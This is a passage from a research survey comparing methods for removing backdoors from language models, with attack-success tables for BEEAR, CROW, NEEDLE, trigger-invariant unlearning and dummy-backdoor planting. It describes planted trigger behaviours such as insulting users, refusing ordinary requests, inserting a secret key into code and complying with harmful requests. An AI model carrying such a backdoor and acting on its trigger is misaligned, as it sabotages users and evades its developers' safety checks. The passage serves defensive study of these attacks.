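BEEAR, one method of this kind, adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the activations $h(x)$ at an intermediate layer. In simplified form, it alternates between two problems:

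$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\delta} L\big(\theta, h(x)+\delta, \text{“Sure”}\big), \qquad \min_{\theta} L\big(\theta, h(x)+\delta^{*}, y_{\text{safe}}\big).$$

It searches for a perturbation that makes the model begin its reply with "Sure", as the model often does when complying with a harmful request. Then it trains the model to give the safe response $y_{\text{safe}}$ despite the perturbation. The defender has to know what the harmful behaviour looks like but doesn't need to know the trigger. I-BAU uses a similar search for image classifiers, but it perturbs the image.

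Iwahana and colleagues tried BEEAR on the same three Llama backdoors. They also had GPT-4o rate the models' helpfulness on general questions, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Trigger | ASR before / after | Helpfulness before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% / 8.1% | 5.3 / 1.6 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% / 58.6% | 5.2 / 4.7 |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% / 16.2% | 5.0 / 4.6 |

BEEAR worked better than safety fine-tuning against all three triggers, but it ruined the model in the case where it came closest to removing the backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues, who were comparing BEEAR with their own method, used the official code with one perturbed layer and one set of learning rates. Tuning BEEAR for each model might give a better balance between removing the backdoor and preserving the model.

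CROW perturbs the model's representation of the input words and trains neighbouring layers to keep their activations similar. In Iwahana and colleagues' tests, it left attack success rates of 76% to 91%. Kim and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher, which lowered the average attack success rate on Gemma to 5.0%, but the model lost 14.8% of its performance on standard benchmarks and gave harmful answers more often. On Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate was still 63.3%.

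### Fine-tuning on a known trigger

A defender who knows the trigger can insert it into ordinary prompts and train the model to answer as if the trigger weren't there. Kim and colleagues compared this training with NEEDLE, their method for editing the backdoor out of the weights. They tested three behaviours, each with two triggers, the made-up word "BadMagic" and a statement of the current year.

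| Backdoor behaviour | ASR after fine-tuning on the trigger | ASR after NEEDLE |
|---|---|---|
| Insults the user | 0–1% | 0.5–3% |
| Refuses ordinary requests | 0.5% | 0–15.5% |
| Adds a secret key to code | 84–91.5% | 0% |

The ranges cover both triggers and both models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. Fine-tuning worked slightly better than NEEDLE against insults. It worked at least as well against refusals in all but one case, where it was half a point worse. It failed almost completely on code.

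Fine-tuning probably failed on code more because of the training prompts than because of the method itself. The attacker had trained the model to add the key only when the prompt contained both the trigger and a request for code. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned it on 100 prompts from a general instruction dataset, most of which would not have activated this backdoor. The model already answered such prompts normally, so training had little to correct. For NEEDLE, they used triggered coding requests, so fine-tuning on those same requests would be a fairer comparison.

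Defenders may need to know both the trigger phrase and when it activates the backdoor.

### Editing out one direction

NEEDLE changes the model's weights so that the attention and MLP modules can no longer write in the backdoor direction. Kim and colleagues estimate this direction at each layer from activations on 100 prompts with and without the trigger, averaged over the whole response. When they used only the last token of the prompt, removing the direction left the attack success rate of Gemma's insult backdoor at 100%. The direction therefore has to describe the model's activations while it generates the response, not only when it finishes reading the trigger.

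The backdoor direction overlaps with the activations that lead the model to refuse harmful requests. For the insult backdoor triggered by "BadMagic", its cosine similarity with the main refusal direction was 0.11 in Gemma and 0.29 in Qwen. With a set of four refusal directions, the overlap rose to 0.40 in Gemma and 0.59 in Qwen. Simply deleting the backdoor direction can therefore make the model less safe.

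A two-dimensional example shows the problem and how NEEDLE deals with it. Let the refusal direction be $r=(1,0)$ and the backdoor direction $b=(0.6,0.8)$. An activation $(1,0)$ represents a full-strength refusal. Removing its component along $b$ gives

$$(1,0) - 0.6\,(0.6,0.8) = (0.64,-0.48),$$

so the refusal loses 36% of its strength.

NEEDLE subtracts only along $u$, the part of $b$ perpendicular to the refusal directions. For a weight matrix $W$, the edit is

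$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}.$$

In the example, $u=(0,0.8)$, and the same edit changes the activation to $(1,-0.75)$. The new activation has no component along $b$ and keeps the refusal at full strength. However, the second coordinate changes more, and that change grows as the backdoor and refusal directions get closer.

Edits to early layers also change what later layers receive. NEEDLE therefore works through the layers in order and adjusts the weights after each edit to restore the original refusal signal. For Gemma's insult backdoor, which had an ASR of 100% before any edit, the results were:

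| Edit | ASR | Rise in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the backdoor direction | 5.5% | 14.0 points |
| Also protect one refusal direction | 2.0% | 11.6 points |
| Protect four refusal directions | 2.0% | 6.7 points |
| Full NEEDLE, with later adjustments | 3.0% | 5.8 points |

Most of the improvement in safety comes from protecting four directions, though harmful answers still increase. Averaged over all six backdoors, the ASR after NEEDLE was 1.7% on Gemma and 5.0% on Qwen, and benchmark performance fell by less than 1%. NEEDLE worked least well against Qwen's refusal backdoor, with ASRs of 11.5% and 15.5%. We would expect this from the two-dimensional example, because the response NEEDLE has to remove closely resembles the one it protects.

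It is less clear whether NEEDLE removes the mechanism that detects the trigger. When Kim and colleagues translated the direction for the insult backdoor into words, they got words such as "stupid" and "idiot". They estimated the direction by comparing activations while the model writes an insult with activations while it writes an ordinary answer, so part of the direction must represent the insult itself. Blocking the direction could stop the output while leaving earlier layers able to recognise the trigger. Kim and colleagues leave for future work whether an edited model can relearn the backdoor.

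### When unlearning moves the trigger to another label

Some defenders try to remove a backdoor with gradient ascent, which trains the model on poisoned examples to raise its loss on the attacker's label. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) explains why this can give the trigger a new target.

Suppose a news classifier is given a sports article containing the trigger and assigns probability 0.90 to "business", 0.07 to "world news", 0.02 to "sport" and 0.01 to "science". One step of gradient ascent on the loss for "business" lowers that label's score and raises each other score in proportion to its current probability. "World news" gains 3.5 times as much as the correct label, "sport". If this continues, the attack success rate (ASR) for "business" falls to zero, but the trigger still makes the model misclassify the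 article.

In Chapagain and colleagues' method, the model sees each clean text $x$ together with a triggered copy $x^t$ and learns to treat them alike. If $p$ and $q$ are its predicted probabilities for the two, the loss is

$$L_{\text{clean}} + D(p\Vert q) + D(q\Vert p) + 0.1\big[1-\cos(h(x),h(x^t))\big] + 0.05\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2.$$

$D$ measures how much the predictions differ, the cosine term compares the internal representations, and the last term keeps the weights near their starting point $\theta_0$. The training objective doesn't assign a new label to inputs that contain the trigger.

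The defender needs the poisoned training data but doesn't need to know the trigger in advance. A clustering method picks out suspicious examples, and the defender looks for words, phrases or sentence structures they share. Chapagain and colleagues don't report how accurately this step finds the poisoned examples, so its errors can't be separated from those of the unlearning method.

They tested 45 combinations of model, dataset and trigger, all in text classification. They mainly measured how closely accuracy on triggered text matched that of a model retrained on clean data. By this measure, their method beat the best alternative in 30 cases, but it had the lower rate of errors towards the attacker's original label in only 17. For a sentence-structure trigger in a Mistral 7B news classifier, accuracy on triggered text was 46.8%, compared with 78.5% after clean retraining.

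Even the retrained models often did much worse on text rewritten for the sentence-structure trigger than on text with an added word or phrase. Rewriting seems to make the text harder to classify, so not every error on triggered text comes from a backdoor.

### Unlearning one backdoor and testing the others

Bouger and colleagues asked whether removing a known backdoor would affect unknown ones in the same model. They planted eight backdoors in versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3, each triggered by a different sequence of three unusual words. Two made the model switch to French or German, two made its text positive or negative, two changed its text to upper or lower case, and two made the model write a fixed sentence giving its name as Bob or Alice.

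They then took one trigger at a time, placed it in 1% of a new set of ordinary texts and left the original continuations unchanged. Training on this set for 20 steps taught the model to ignore that trigger. A control run used the same kind of text with no triggers, and the backdoors survived.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also disabled the French one, but removing the "Bob" backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. The fixed-sentence backdoors largely survived the removal of any other kind of backdoor. Knowledge and reasoning scores changed little during the removals.

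The effect also occurred in Gaperon, a French-English model whose developers had planted language-switching backdoors during its original training. Removing either of Gaperon-8B's language backdoors also removed the other and weakened the lower-case backdoor, which Bouger and colleagues had added later. Earlier work that they cite found that Gaperon's triggers mostly activate the same attention heads that normally control the output language. If the French and German backdoors share these heads, that could explain why removing one affects both.

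To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each attention head and MLP changes during a removal. Let $\bar d_{i,c}$ be the average change in component $c$ during removal $i$, measured on prompts with the trigger of interest. The distance between two removals is

$$\sum_{c}\left|\bar d_{i,c}-\bar d_{j,c}\right|.$$

Removing one backdoor tended to disable another when it changed the model's components by about the same amounts as removing the other backdoor did. The greater the distance between the two sets of changes, the higher the remaining attack success rate tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.95 in Llama and Qwen and about 0.7 in Gaperon.

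This correlation is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it looks. Whatever disables a backdoor, the model's activations on triggered prompts should then resemble those after the backdoor is removed directly. The distance also compares only the size of each change, so it can be zero for two removals that change a component in opposite directions.

The triggers were also very similar, and a model that learns to ignore one sequence of three odd words may learn to ignore odd sequences in general. Bouger and colleagues tested this on one pair of backdoors by replacing the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji one, but removing the emoji one noticeably weakened the French one. They note that this pair already showed limited transfer with ordinary triggers, so the test doesn't show how much the trigger's form matters.

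### Planting a dummy backdoor

Bouger and colleagues suggest that a defender could plant a dummy backdoor and then remove it, hoping that this also disables an attacker's backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues tested this idea on a model that might contain an unknown backdoor. To plant the dummy, they fine-tuned the model on 200 harmful requests containing the word "BadMagic", paired with harmful answers, along with harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals. They then removed the dummy by fine-tuning the model on 200 "BadMagic" requests paired with refusals.

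| Unknown trigger | Llama-3.1-8B, ASR before / after | Qwen2.5-7B, ASR before / after | Mistral-7B, ASR before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% / 1.0% | 84.9% / 1.0% | 77.8% / 0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% / 7.1% | 87.9% / 3.0% | 86.9% / 1.0% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% / 2.0% | 74.8% / 1.0% | 54.6% / 0% |

The procedure never uses the unknown trigger and takes less than nine minutes on one graphics card. Helpfulness rose slightly in Llama but fell by about half a point in Mistral. The method also worked when the dummy trigger was a style or a sentence structure.

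Extra practice in refusing probably doesn't explain everything, since safety fine-tuning on the same Llama backdoors left the ASR at 87.9% for the Shakespearean trigger. But none of the comparisons tests the second stage alone, with refusals of "BadMagic" requests and no dummy planted first. Such a test would be useful because "BadMagic" already had some effect before the planting stage. In the Llama model with the random-string backdoor, it raised the share of harmful requests not refused from 5% to 33%. Training on any strange word might therefore weaken that backdoor directly.

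Iwahana and colleagues argue that the dummy works because backdoors with the same purpose use similar internal mechanisms. They trained models with two backdoors each and compared the backdoor directions. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same kind and often 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different kinds.

Part of this similarity may exist because both triggers lead to similar harmful answers. To check, they added a control, an optimized string of text that made the model comply without either trigger. On 16 requests where all three methods produced similar answers, the two backdoors still resembled each other more than either resembled the control. This supports a shared mechanism, though the sample is small.

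The dummy backdoor's purpose must be similar to the real one's. When Iwahana and colleagues used a dummy that made the model insult the user, removing it lowered the attack success rate of a harmful-request backdoor only from 79.8% to 61.6% in Llama and from 82.8% to 48.5% in Qwen. In Mistral, the rate rose by one percentage point.

This seems to conflict with Bouger and colleagues' finding that removing a German backdoor can disable a letter-case one. But in their experiments the correct response to every trigger was to continue the text normally, and that shared response may matter as much as any similarity between the backdoors. An insult dummy teaches the model to answer harmless requests without an insult, which gives it no practice in refusing harmful ones.

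### What the defender has to know

Methods for removing backdoors from language models require different kinds of knowledge, so their attack success rates aren't directly comparable. Removing a backdoor is easier when the trigger is already known.

| Method | What the defender needs | Result on triggers not used in the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety fine-tuning | The unwanted behaviour | ASR of 24–88% |
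| BEEAR | The unwanted behaviour | ASR of 8–59% |
| Fine-tuning on the trigger | The trigger and when it works | Not tested |
| NEEDLE | The trigger and when it works | Not tested |
| Trigger-invariant unlearning | Poisoned data from which to estimate the trigger | Not tested |
| Unlearning one backdoor | One trigger in the model | Some backdoors disabled, others unchanged |
| Dummy backdoor, same behaviour | The unwanted behaviour | ASR of 0–7% |
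| Dummy backdoor, different behaviour | A guess at the behaviour, which turns out wrong | ASR of 48–84% |

The dummy backdoor has the best results against unknown triggers, but only when the defender guesses the behaviour correctly. A defender could plant several dummies with different purposes, though Iwahana and colleagues warn that this would take more resources and might harm the model. They also didn't test an attacker who knows about the defence and trains a backdoor whose internal effects differ from those of likely dummies.

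None of the four 2026 studies tests how quickly a repaired language model relearns its backdoor. In Min and colleagues' image classifiers, retraining with at most ten triggered images brought back backdoors that had seemed almost gone. A low attack success rate after one of the language-model repairs could therefore mean that the backdoor is suppressed rather than removed.
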